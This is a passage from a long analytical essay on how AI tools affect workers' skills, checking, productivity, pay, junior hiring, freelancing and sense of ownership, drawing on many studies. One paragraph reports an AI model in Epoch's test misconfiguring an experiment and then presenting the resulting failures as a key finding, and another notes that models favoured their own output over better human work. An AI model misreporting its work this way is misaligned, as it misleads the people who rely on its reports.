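With the tool that is five times as accurate, a practised lawyer prevents 1.8 more errors a month than one whose skill has lapsed. If an error costs $1,000 to fix, the skill is worth $1,800 a month. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the skill is worth only $90 a month, and the firm could sensibly let it lapse. But if an error costs $1 million, the skill is worth $90,000 a month at the same error rate. Better tools will therefore make the skill of checking unimportant much earlier for a newsletter than for a drug dose.

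The calculation treats all errors as equally easy to find, but they probably won't be. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer about "simple errors or hallucinations", which makes them harder to describe. They are presumably also harder to notice. If the obvious mistakes disappear first, a checker whose skill hasn't changed will miss a growing share of those that remain.

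Margondai and colleagues suggest that firms measure what share of the AI's errors their staff miss by planting known errors in its work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

### When the checker makes things worse

Checkers also introduce mistakes into good work. At the invented firm, the original lawyer corrected eight bad contracts in every hundred, so checking helped overall as long as the lawyer introduced mistakes into less than almost 9% of the good ones. If the tool errs 2% of the time and the lawyer misses half of the errors, checking fixes one contract in a hundred, and it does more harm than good if the lawyer damages more than about 1% of the good ones. As a tool becomes more accurate, checking its work remains worthwhile only if the checker introduces fewer mistakes.

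Margondai and colleagues summarise an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better.

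In a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores on diagnostic reasoning. Doctors with it scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This is probably the best argument for letting some skills go. But most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed used simpler systems than today's, and the results varied enormously. An employer also has to know that the AI is better than the human at a particular kind of work before removing the human. The researchers already knew the right answers in their experiments, whereas a law firm needs someone with legal skill to work them out.

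Keeping an unskilled person in the process for appearances is hard to defend on either view. Green studied 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and concluded that people mostly can't provide this oversight, so the requirement creates a false sense of security.

Another AI could do some of the checking, as copies of Claude did for Bun. If a second system caught 80% of the errors, it would cut a 2% error rate to 0.4% before a person saw the work. That works only if the second system doesn't miss the same errors as the first. De Freitas and colleagues note that separate AI sessions tend to produce similar ideas, and those sessions may well make similar mistakes.

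Another approach is to have two AIs argue opposite sides. Margondai and colleagues report that in a study by Khan and colleagues, debates raised the accuracy of weaker judges from 60% to 88% when the debaters had information the judges lacked. Kenton and colleagues found that the gain shrank or disappeared in other settings.

### What the tools could do in late 2026

This all depends on the error rate, which is hard to measure for ordinary office work because most AI tests use questions with a known answer. The research group Epoch AI tested AI models more realistically by giving them its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October 2026 version of the test. Six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning research projects. Each model got roughly the same background as a new employee, plus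 its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. The researchers warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to that point, because the models may have met the easier criteria. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back.

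In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reader who had never run such an experiment could easily have believed it.

In November, Hong tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which makes them less reliable for checking work. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points more than the leading models had scored a few weeks earlier in October, although this comparison holds only if the grading was equally strict both times.

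Epoch used only a few tasks, and its work is unusual, so the exact scores wouldn't carry over to a bank or a law firm. The test also allows only one attempt, which makes it harder than normal use, where people ask for corrections.

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, including architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026), which means the AI still fell short on about five projects out of six.

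AI can complete a task some of the time before it can do so reliably. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete half of the time, and found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis by Ord, who calculated from METR's data that tasks AI can complete 80% of the time are about a quarter as long. Closing that gap takes two doublings, so at that pace AI would go from completing a given task half of the time to completing it 80% of the time in about 14 months, or less if progress has sped up since. Few employers would accept one failure in five without checking the work, and estimates for near-perfect reliability are much more uncertain.

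None of this suggests that progress is about to stall. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, scoring above an earlier trend. Epoch also now partly automates basic chart-making, which Hong and colleagues dropped from their test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try.

### Which skills are likely to last longest

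In Epoch's October test, the models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement, such as designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Fable 5.1 drew a cluttered graphic even when given many examples of Epoch's style, while an Epoch designer made a simple one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet? Not yet, but it will claim otherwise* (Owen and Bye, 2026) found a similar weakness in research. Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models hadn't seen. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, after using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

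These results suggest that framing a problem and judging quality are worth more than producing a first draft, at least for now. They are weaker evidence about how long that will last. When researchers wrote a set of graduate-level science questions in late 2023, experts scored 65% and the best model 39%, but models overtook the experts within about a year. Margondai and colleagues admit that several of the human advantages they list narrowed or disappeared while they were writing. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic level, although top players still do far better than AI at the hardest level.

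The reason people have an advantage over AI is a better guide than current scores to whether unaided skill will still matter. De Freitas and colleagues try to separate limits that better AI will remove from limits that come from people and organisations. Some of the most original product ideas come from users whose needs are so extreme that nothing on the market works for them. These users learn what is wrong with existing products through practice and never write most of it down, so a model trained on text has little to learn it from. The same is presumably true of a lawyer who knows from years of meetings that a client will never enforce a certain clause. The lawyer's advantage would shrink if firms recorded more of those meetings and let AI use the recordings.

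Long experience can also be a drawback. De Freitas and colleagues note that experts often keep returning to familiar solutions, and suggest asking AI how an uninformed outsider would approach the problem.

Margondai and colleagues point out that "judgement" covers both the ability to decide what to aim for and what would count as success, and the ability to tell whether a piece of work achieves it. The first seems more likely to last, because clients still choose their own goals when AI gets better at meeting them, and people don't obviously get worse at deciding what they want when someone else does the work. But knowing which goals are realistic takes some knowledge of the work.

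The ability to tell whether work is good will probably fade without practice, and it will matter more where mistakes take longer to come to light. When a program crashes or a chart doesn't match its table, a person with little skill can send it back. A flaw in a pension plan may stay hidden for twenty years, so tests can't replace an expert's judgement there. The delay will also make it hard for AI developers to collect the feedback they need to train a model to do better.

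## Who receives the gain and who bears the loss

When a worker relies on AI, the employer gets the extra output straight away. If the worker's skills fade, the harm may appear years later, and much of it falls on the worker, who takes those weaker skills to the next job. Relying on AI can therefore produce a net gain for the two combined and still leave the worker worse off.

### When relying on AI pays

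A small model with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Suppose an analyst relies on AI. On days when she can use it, she produces g more than she did before she had it. On days when she can't, she produces s less than before, because she is out of practice. If q is the chance of being without AI on any given day, relying on it pays when

(1 − q) × g > q × s

She breaks even at q = g ÷ (g + s). With g = 5 and s = 20, that is 20%, so relying on AI makes sense if she expects to be without it less than one day in five. Outages alone would rarely reach that level, but she may also have to work without AI when a client forbids it, a job interview tests her without it, or the tool can't help with a problem.

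Now suppose the employer keeps three quarters of g, perhaps by raising the worker's targets but not her pay, while she still bears all of s. Her gain on a day with AI is 1.25, and her break-even point falls to about 6% (1.25 ÷ 21.25). If she is without AI 10% of the time, her reliance still adds a combined 2.5 a day on average, but the employer gains about 3.4 and she loses about 0.9.

This is one way a sensible worker can come to regret relying on AI. At 10%, the analyst was right to start if she kept the whole gain at first, but by the time her employer raised the targets, her skill had faded and she couldn't easily go back. She could also be unlucky and lose her job in a year when other employers test applicants without AI.

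The model leaves out at least three things:

- *Skill not yet learned.* A trainee has no skill to lose. What the trainee gives up is the ability, and the pay, they would have had in ten years, which could be worth far more than any daily loss.
- *Rivals who use AI.* If the analyst's colleagues all use AI and her employer sets targets by their output, refusing to use it might cost her 2 a day. She would then rely on it and lose 0.9, even though she was better off before anyone had it.
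- *Changing tools.* Better tools raise g, and they lower q if they can handle more problems. But s may grow the longer she goes without practice.

### How better AI can lower output

The analyst in this model can only rely on AI or not. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, let workers choose how much effort to make, and that choice affects how skilled they become. The economists make three main assumptions:

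1. Skill, effort and AI can replace one another. A worker's total input is skill + effort + AI assistance, and output rises with input, though each extra unit adds no more than the last and eventually adds less.
2. Every unit of effort costs the worker the same.
3. Workers are short-sighted. They choose the effort that suits them best today and ignore what it does to their skill.

A worker adds effort until another unit would bring in too little to justify the work. If that point comes when skill, effort and AI add up to 10, someone with a skill of 4 puts in 6 units of effort. Given an AI tool that contributes 3, they cut their effort to 3 and produce the same amount as before. Output rises only when skill and AI together exceed 10, and by then the worker is making no effort. In this basic version, better AI never lowers output, but workers may take the whole benefit as reduced effort.

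In the extended model, where skill depends on effort, better AI can reduce output. Workers who make more effort are more likely to move up a skill level, and forgetting causes workers to drop to lower levels at a constant rate. Better AI reduces effort, so in the long run more workers end up at the lower skill levels.

To see how this affects output, suppose that half of a firm's staff are skilled and produce 120 each, while the other half are beginners and produce 100. The average is 110. A better tool then raises the skilled workers' output to 125. The beginners still produce 100 because they use the tool to save effort, and as a result only 30% of the staff are now skilled. The average falls to 107.5, although nobody at either skill level produces less than before. (These numbers are invented too.)

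Aouad and colleagues prove that this kind of decline happens when skill responds strongly to effort, relative to how much the AI adds to output, and people forget quickly enough. If they forget very slowly, nearly everyone reaches the highest skill level anyway. With only two skill levels, output can rise, fall and then rise again as the AI improves, because a good enough tool makes up for the missing skill.

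Unreliable AI can lower output even if nobody's skill changes. For example, a beginner might be able to complete a task worth 1 alone, with effort equivalent to a loss of 0.5. An AI tool can do the whole task but works only 70% of the time, and the worker has to decide how much effort to make before finding out whether it has worked. Doing the task by hand gives them a net benefit of 0.5, while relying on the AI gives them 0.7 on average, so they choose the AI. This makes the worker better off, but average output falls from 1 to 0.7, leaving anyone who was counting on the finished task worse off.

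The economists show that this can happen when returns to extra input diminish at an increasing rate. The problem disappears if workers can see when the AI has failed and step in. Skilled workers are presumably better at this, and in the last version of the model they notice more failures, do more of the work themselves and so stay skilled, while less skilled workers trust bad output and lose more skill. A workforce can then split into a skilled group and an unskilled one, though not if everyone is equally good at spotting failures.

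All these results are about what can happen, and the paper includes no data on how often it does. The link between effort and learning is also open to question, because people who practised with AI in the cover letter experiments typed far less and learned more. Not all workers are short-sighted, either. Some of Anthropic's engineers solve problems without Claude to stay in practice.

The model also does not include an employer. Aouad and colleagues describe related work by Siderius, Shumsky and Taylor that does, in which the firm's most profitable choice can erode its workers' skill in the long run.

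### What happens to the time people save

Some workers keep the gain as rest. In the South Korean survey from Suh and Oh's *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), AI users took about half an hour of extra breaks in a 40-hour week. People who saved more time didn't produce noticeably more, but they were more satisfied with their jobs, even when their output hadn't changed. The effect on satisfaction was small, about 0.15 points on a scale from −5 to 5 for the average user's time savings.

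The output figures are less trustworthy than the rest. Workers rated their current output against a pre-AI level of 100, and 36% of users reported a decline. Some of them were still getting used to the tools, but others may have misunderstood the question. If workers guessed at both their time and their output, their answers would also hide a real link between the two.

Suh and Oh think workers rest more because many have a fixed amount to produce. They suggest that employers will need performance incentives and redesigned jobs to turn the saved time into output. That would raise productivity, but workers would lose some of their extra rest.

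At a US technology company with 200 employees, people seem to have done the opposite and filled the time with more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing the company and carried out more than 40 interviews for a study with Aruna Ranganathan. In an interview with Counts, who writes for Berkeley's business school, Ye described three changes:

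- People took on work that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted.
- They sent prompts during lunch, before meetings and in the evening, so the day had fewer natural breaks.
- They kept several jobs going at once, with AI working on one while they did another.

Nobody had ordered them to do this, and many enjoyed it in the moment. Looking back over a longer period, some said they felt busier and less able to switch off. Ye thinks a vicious cycle can follow, in which extra effort gradually becomes the standard everyone has to meet. In a blog post about the study, *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, the programmer Willison (2026) recognised the pattern and called the productivity boost "exhausting".

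Evidence from a single company without a comparison group can't show how common this is, and people at technology firms may be unusually keen to try things. *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) provides some broader evidence, using time diaries from 2004 to 2023. People in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours and had less leisure. The economists suggest, among other explanations, that AI makes an extra hour of work more valuable and makes it easier for employers to monitor staff. But an occupation's exposure is a poor guide to whether a particular person uses AI, and the diaries end about a year after ChatGPT came out.

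The Korean and Berkeley findings can both be right. A clerk with forty claims to process can stop when they are done, whereas a software developer always has another feature to build. Workers with open-ended jobs are therefore more likely to lose the saved time to new tasks, and once their colleagues start doing more, each of them finds it harder not to do the same.

### Pay

If employers shared the gain with workers, pay should eventually rise. Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found no sign of this in the Danish records for any occupation, and its margin of error rules out effects larger than 1%. Their *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026) again found no effect, for workers or whole workplaces, even though most employers in exposed occupations by then had some kind of chatbot initiative.

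According to TechRadar's *Generative AI isn't biting into wages, replacing workers, and isn't saving time*, the time savings led to higher earnings "3-7% of the time". That probably means workers received 3% to 7% of the value of the time they saved. Someone who saved 3% of their hours would then earn 0.1% to 0.2% more. In the break-even model, an analyst who keeps 5% of the gain should not rely on AI if she expects to be without it more than about 1% of the time.

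That calculation understates the benefit to anyone whose day also gets easier. Nor did Danish employers necessarily keep the other 95%, because a firm has little extra output to share if workers rest during the time they save or spend it on chores that AI has created. TechRadar mentions teachers, for example, who now have to check whether pupils have used AI to cheat.

When output does rise, who benefits depends partly on workers' bargaining power. Jiang and colleagues found that the workday lengthened more in competitive markets, where workers have little power to keep the gains and firms or consumers often get them instead. For example, if every accounting firm in a city can prepare a tax return in half the time, competition may push the price down until clients get most of the benefit. The accountants then have to prepare more returns to earn what they did before.

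### The decline in junior hiring

For people at the start of their careers, the loss may be a job they never get. Merola and colleagues describe a US study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The decline is relative to a comparison group, so it doesn't mean that 16% of these workers lost their jobs.

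Researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline. Frank and colleagues, and separately Iscenko and Millet, point out that it began before ChatGPT's release and coincided with a rise in interest rates, which affected some of the same industries. Firms that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, so higher rates could hurt young people most even without AI. This is a strong objection to blaming AI for the start of the decline, but it explains later years less well, because AI could have prolonged a slump that interest rates began.

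Merola and colleagues consider a British study by Klein Teeselink potentially the strongest evidence that AI is to blame for the loss of junior jobs. The study found that firms whose work was highly exposed to AI cut junior positions. But it relies on LinkedIn, where professionals are overrepresented, and covers only 30 months, so something else may have affected the same firms. Danish records covering the whole labour market show practically no effect of AI adoption on jobs through 2024. Denmark may differ from Britain and the United States, and none of this evidence is much help in judging the effects of the agents that became common in 2026.

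In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on an MIT study they led of more than 20 companies, mostly large and long established, in industries including health care, finance, retail and manufacturing. Between 2023 and 2025 they found no significant layoffs linked to AI. Hiring of junior software developers had slowed, but they couldn't tell whether AI was already doing the juniors' work or managers only expected that it soon would. Such expectations can keep a graduate from getting a job even if they turn out to be wrong. In customer service, job postings started falling a year before ChatGPT appeared.

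Executives and employees expect AI to have opposite effects on employment. Merola and colleagues report that executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues predicted AI would cut employment by 0.7% over three years, while employees in a parallel survey predicted a rise of 0.5%. Both predicted changes are small, but executives decide whom to hire.

AI doesn't have to reduce the demand for beginners. One retailer in the MIT study gave shop assistants a chatbot on a tablet so that new staff could answer customers' questions. A tool like that makes beginners more useful. But when the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used AI to assemble applications for regulatory approval, Armstrong and Shah concluded that novices couldn't do the job because they wouldn't know whether the text was right. Firms that mainly buy tools whose output a novice can't check have a reason to hire fewer juniors. Each firm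 can save money this way for years, but, as the Brookings commentary argues, the industry will eventually run short of experts.

### Freelancers

Checking AI's work can be well paid or poorly paid. Armstrong and Shah compare nuclear plant operators, who are well paid for supervising automated systems, with factory workers who watch over machines for much less. Freelancers seem to be heading for the poorly paid kind of work. Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that clients now write the first draft with AI and hire a freelancer only to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work.

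The same thing happened earlier in translation. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing translations to "post-editing", which means correcting the machine's output for lower pay. Suppose an agency pays 60% of the full rate per word. To earn as much per hour as before, the translator has to work 1.67 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). That is easy with a good draft. When the draft reads well but is subtly wrong, fixing it can take longer than starting afresh, and the translator earns less per hour while the agency still pays the reduced rate.

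Rajpal thinks freelancers lose skill as well as income. Most of them learn through paid work and have no employer to train them, so a writer who spends the week removing a chatbot's mistakes gets little practice at writing. As the tools improve, their output will need less correction, and the writer may then lose that work too, without having kept up their writing or learned a new skill.

There is reasonable evidence that demand for freelancers has fallen. Rajpal cites a study by Demirci and colleagues, in which the drop was sharpest in coding, writing and image creation, and one by Hui and colleagues, in which freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI lost contracts and earnings. The evidence is mixed on which freelancers lose most. Hui and colleagues found that top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse, while Merola and colleagues cite research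 by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand fell for less experienced freelancers. Some freelancers also benefit, since demand for skills such as machine learning has risen.

In research by Kim and colleagues, people offered lower pay to workers who had used AI, though the quality was the same, because they thought the work had taken less effort. If clients do the same, freelancers who are open about using AI will earn less, which gives them a reason to hide it.

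There is much less evidence for lost skill. Rajpal's short workshop position paper draws its account of how clients behave from interviews that were still unpublished, and it reports no tests of freelancers' writing or coding before and after the change. Correcting drafts may also teach people something, as it seems to have done for the patent lawyers, although they already knew their profession and had colleagues to learn from. Freelancers also use AI to teach themselves new skills, but they tend to pick skills that will bring in work this month, which Rajpal contrasts with learning that builds up over years.

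In the break-even model, a freelancer bears the whole loss of skill (s) and keeps the productivity gain (g) only until clients learn how quickly the work now goes. Rajpal proposes that platforms pay properly for correction and offer their own training, but a platform that can easily find another freelancer has little reason to do either.

### What employers do to preserve skill

Employees at least have someone who could train them, but they often get little training. One insurance company in the MIT study gave its staff an AI platform and a 10-minute tutorial on using it securely. The tutorial wasn't designed to protect anyone's skills, and Armstrong and Shah found no consensus among companies on what training people need. Many firms assumed that "AI skills" would become essential but weren't sure what those skills were.

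Public policy has a similar emphasis. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, required organisations that use AI to make sure their staff understand it well enough, according to the Digital Skills & Jobs Platform. Knowing when a chatbot is likely to be wrong will help workers make fewer mistakes with it, but it won't maintain their ability to draft a contract without one.

Some companies worry about the loss. A financial firm told the MIT researchers that its teams seemed to collaborate less as they used AI more. When a worker asks AI what a colleague in another department would say, both save time, but neither learns from the other. Armstrong and Shah therefore advise companies to preserve teamwork even where one person with AI could do the job alone. They also want employers to build expertise in their field and design tools that encourage learning.

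They also worry that workers can hand in impressive work they don't understand, because managers rarely check it closely enough to trace a mistake back to the worker. Like Margondai and colleagues, they suggest planting errors, and they would also reward workers for vigilance. Airport security similarly uses random extra screening.

None of the ten lessons in the MIT report calls for regular practice without AI or for limits on how juniors use it. People who do practise unaided usually choose to do so themselves, like the cancer specialist who planned a treatment by hand each week. Some workers favour limits on juniors, but there is no evidence yet on whether they help. A ban would protect practice, but it could also deprive trainees of good examples and explanations and leave them unprepared for jobs in which everyone else uses AI.

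The lessons come from interviews, mostly with managers, and the researchers didn't test whether following them preserves skill. The same is true of the "AI practice" that Ye recommends to Counts, which includes pauses before big decisions and protected time for talking to colleagues. The closest thing to a test comes from education, where a tutor that gave hints avoided the harm done by an ordinary chatbot. An employer could run a similar trial by giving randomly chosen teams practice time and testing everyone without AI a year later.

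Practising without AI may take up less time than managers fear. People still get work done while they practise, so the firm loses only the time AI would have saved. If AI saves a typical user about two hours a week, doing a fifth of their AI-assisted work unaided would add around 25 minutes a week, plus any delay because they are rusty.

Even so, the employer may have no reason to pay for it. Suppose that practice lowers the analyst's g from 5 to 4, because it takes time, but halves her loss on days without AI. She is again without AI 10% of the time, and her employer keeps three quarters of g:

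| Average change per day (invented numbers) | No practice | Regular practice |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Analyst | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Both together | +2.5 | +2.6 |

Practice leaves the worker and employer slightly better off combined, but the employer worse off. If the employer also bore three quarters of the loss on days without AI, it would do slightly better by paying for practice (1.95 a day with practice, 1.875 without). A firm whose staff stay for decades is closer to that position than one that expects its staff to leave within two years.

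## Which tasks workers keep, and whether the work feels like their own

A person can lose the sense that work is theirs without losing any skill. An experienced lawyer may still review contracts well without AI, yet feel that a review isn't theirs because AI wrote most of it. Someone who never learned to build a financial model may feel proud of one that AI built under their direction.

Workers can also be willing to answer for work that doesn't feel like their own, or the reverse. The lawyer may feel no attachment to the review but still sign it and take the blame for a missed clause. A colleague may be proud of a report until a client finds a mistake, and then say that the AI made it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI wrote postcards for participants, who felt little ownership of the messages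 but didn't credit AI as the author either.

### What 1,250 professionals wanted to keep

Before interviewing 81,000 Claude users, Anthropic tested its AI interviewer on 1,250 professionals. Anthropic (2025), in *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, explains that it found them through crowdworking platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay, but took only people whose main job was something else. There were three samples:

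- 1,000 people from the general workforce, with the largest groups in education (17%), computing and mathematics (16%), and arts, design and media (14%)
- 125 creative professionals, about half of them writers and a fifth visual artists
- 125 scientists from more than 50 disciplines

Each person also answered a survey, and an AI tool helped the researchers find common themes in the transcripts.

In the general sample, 86% said AI saved them time and 65% were satisfied with its role in their work. People mostly wanted to hand over routine work and keep the tasks that define their profession, though Anthropic doesn't say how many felt this way. A pastor, for example, hoped to spend less time on administration and more with people.

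In the general sample, 55% were anxious about how AI would affect their future. A quarter of this anxious group, or about 14% of the whole sample, set limits on their use of AI. One educator, for example, always wrote their own lesson plans. Another quarter of the anxious group took on new responsibilities or more specialised work. But 48% of the whole sample had considered moving towards jobs in which they would manage AI systems instead of doing the technical work themselves.

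The scientists still formed hypotheses and ran experiments themselves, and used AI mainly for reviewing literature, coding and writing. This was only partly by choice. In 79% of the interviews, the main obstacle to using AI more was its perceived unreliability or a lack of trust in it, and 91% wanted more help from AI, often including suggestions for new ideas. If the tools improve enough, many scientists will presumably hand over more tasks. According to *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), journalists may welcome AI's help but strongly resist letting it come up with the core ideas of their work, which seems to be an objection on principle.

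### Control in principle and in practice

Of the 125 creatives, 97% said AI saved them time and 68% said it improved their work. All of them wanted to stay in control of what they made, but many described moments when AI made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". A musician hated to admit that a plugin had most of the control.

Some of these people may have meant different things by control. An artist who can reject any suggestion has the final say, even if most of the ideas come from AI. That artist can take responsibility for the work but may still not feel that it is their own.

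The same ambiguity affects how people describe their use of AI in general. In the interviews, 65% said its main role was augmentation and 35% said it was automation. In Anthropic's records of Claude conversations, the split was 47% to 49%, with the rest unclassified. Anthropic offers five possible explanations:

1. The people it interviewed may differ from the users in its records.
2. People may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so that a conversation looks more like automation than it was.
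3. They may use other companies' AI for some tasks.
4. What people say about their habits may not match what they do.
5. Using AI may feel more collaborative than the conversations suggest.

The gap may also have a simpler explanation, since the 65% is a share of people and the 47% is a share of conversations. Suppose 65 people in 100 use augmentation in 60% of their chats and the other 35 use it in 23%. If everyone chats equally often, augmentation makes up 47% of all chats (0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23%), even if all 100 describe their main use correctly. The gap is therefore weak evidence that workers misjudge who does the work.

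The interviews have other limits. Crowdworkers may be more experienced with AI than most people, or more positive about it. Most of those interviewed were in Western countries. They also knew that an AI was asking the questions, as did the people in the later interviews.

### Writers who see AI as a rival

Writers have reason to care which tasks they keep, since AI can do a version of nearly all of them. Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026), in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*, surveyed 403 Americans who write for a living, including journalists, copywriters and technical writers. They asked how much each person saw AI as a rival and how much as a collaborator. The largest group saw it as both.

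The table compares each group with the writers who saw AI as neither. Differences are in points on a seven-point scale, and a dash means no statistically clear difference.

| How writers saw AI | People | Effort to maintain skills | Productivity | Job satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65 | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Rival only | 84 | – | – | – |
| Collaborator only | 108 | – | +0.75 | +0.44 |
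| Both | 146 | +0.49 | +0.46 | – |

Across the whole sample, writers with a stronger sense of rivalry reported putting more effort into all four kinds of skill surveyed: cognitive, writing, social and tacit (know-how that is hard to put into words). Those with a stronger sense of collaboration reported more effort only on cognitive skills. Both attitudes were linked to changes in the job, but collaborators were more likely to reorganise their tasks, while rivals were more likely to change how they worked with other people.

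Seeing AI as both a rival and a collaborator might be a good compromise, since writers who did so reported that they were productive and kept working on their skills. But Varanasi and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether seeing AI as a rival makes people practise or whether people who take pride in their skills are quicker to see it that way. They also relied on self-reported effort and didn't test anyone's writing. Their abstract says collaboration comes "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but this goes beyond their data, and collaborators didn't report making less effort than other writers.

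Writers in every group used AI least for tasks they considered themselves expert at, and most for work that was difficult, repetitive, inessential to their role or outside their expertise. Some had stopped developing half-learned skills because AI could fill the gaps. Dividing work this way protects people's existing skills but can keep them from developing others.

### Hiding AI from colleagues

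Workers also have to decide whether to tell anyone which tasks they give to AI. In Anthropic's interviews, 69% of the general sample mentioned the stigma of using AI at work, and 70% of creatives mentioned trying to manage their peers' judgement. A fact-checker stayed silent when a colleague said they hated AI. A salesperson had heard that people feel slighted when they can tell that AI wrote an email they received.

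In *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) studied how relying on generative AI at work affects learning. In December 2024 and January 2025 they interviewed 19 knowledge workers, including a trainee solicitor, an accountant and several people in software and marketing. All used generative AI at work at least once a week, and none worked for an organisation that banned it.

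Many had learned to remove the signs of AI from their work, and the researchers distinguish two motives. Some wanted to avoid being judged. The trainee solicitor kept quiet about AI around older colleagues who thought she should look things up in books, and a cybersecurity engineer wouldn't discuss it while her employer's policy was still a draft. Others removed the signs because they thought AI's writing was mediocre, and being able to improve it confirmed their expertise. A university lecturer checked his own writing for the telltale words, such as "delves", that are used to catch students.

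The second motive makes it harder to call concealment dishonest. A marketing coordinator who reworks a draft until it carries her "own personal stamp" has contributed more to it than someone who openly forwards what the chatbot wrote. But other people can't tell whether she reworked the draft or only deleted the words that sounded like AI.

Whatever the motive, hiding AI use makes it harder for people to learn from each other. One software engineer discovered in a team meeting that AI could write tests for his code, which hadn't occurred to him. But when a social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula, he didn't tell her how, so she didn't learn that she could have fixed it the same way. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he liked the idea that she would come back to him with other problems.

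Xia and colleagues studied only 19 people, so they can show why workers hide their use of AI but not how often. They cite research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40% lower than their reports of other people's. This suggests that many understate their use, though some of the gap could come from people overestimating how much their colleagues use AI. Some participants also kept quiet without trying to hide anything. Several said nothing because their colleagues weren't interested, and one thought AI was no more worth discussing than a search engine.

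### Experiments on felt authorship

Researchers usually study how AI affects ownership by asking people to write something and then rate how much it feels like theirs. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people three professional writing tasks of at least 200 words. Everyone wrote an email without AI, a proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. The AI suggested one sentence at a time, and only when asked.

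| Compared with the email (seven-point scales) | Proposal with AI | Cover letter with "Emma" |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | −1.03 | −0.85 |
| Mental workload | −0.88 | −0.91 |
| Quality | −0.28 | −0.18 |
| Share of text from AI | 31% | 28% |

People felt a good deal less ownership of what they wrote with AI, although they had written about 70% of the words themselves. But the task without AI was always the email, and people might feel closer to an email than to a proposal even if they wrote both alone, so the type of document may explain part of the difference. That explanation is less convincing for the cover letter, which is about the writer. The ownership score also averages answers about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection, so it doesn't show whether people became less willing to take responsibility for the text.

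A second part of the experiment avoids the problem of comparing different documents. For a random half of the participants, the AI imitated the style of a sample of their earlier writing. Their sense of ownership was 0.43 points higher than the other half's, and they accepted about five percentage points more of the AI's text. People can therefore feel greater ownership of a text even when they wrote less of it themselves.

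Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes the experiment that most clearly compares ways of using AI. About 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management did a writing task typical of their jobs. The researchers told some to write alone, some to work on their own ideas with AI, and some to copy and paste what AI produced. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

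People who copied from AI felt nearly 20% less ownership of the work than those who wrote alone. They also found it about 10% less meaningful and were about 10% less confident that they could do it without AI. People who worked with AI on their own ideas gave about the same ratings as those who wrote alone.

Participants felt little ownership of the text, which is unsurprising because a researcher had told them to paste it in. Their lower confidence is more interesting because it persisted after they had done the second task by themselves. But the session took only 20 to 30 minutes, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, let alone for a career. Penn State also reports no test of how well people wrote.

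Other experiments also suggest that ownership depends on how much people direct the work. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* summarises research in which people felt more ownership when AI edited their text than when it wrote the text, and when they inserted its suggestions by hand. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who had to give longer instructions for a short story felt more ownership of it, although the experiment had usable data from only 31 participants.

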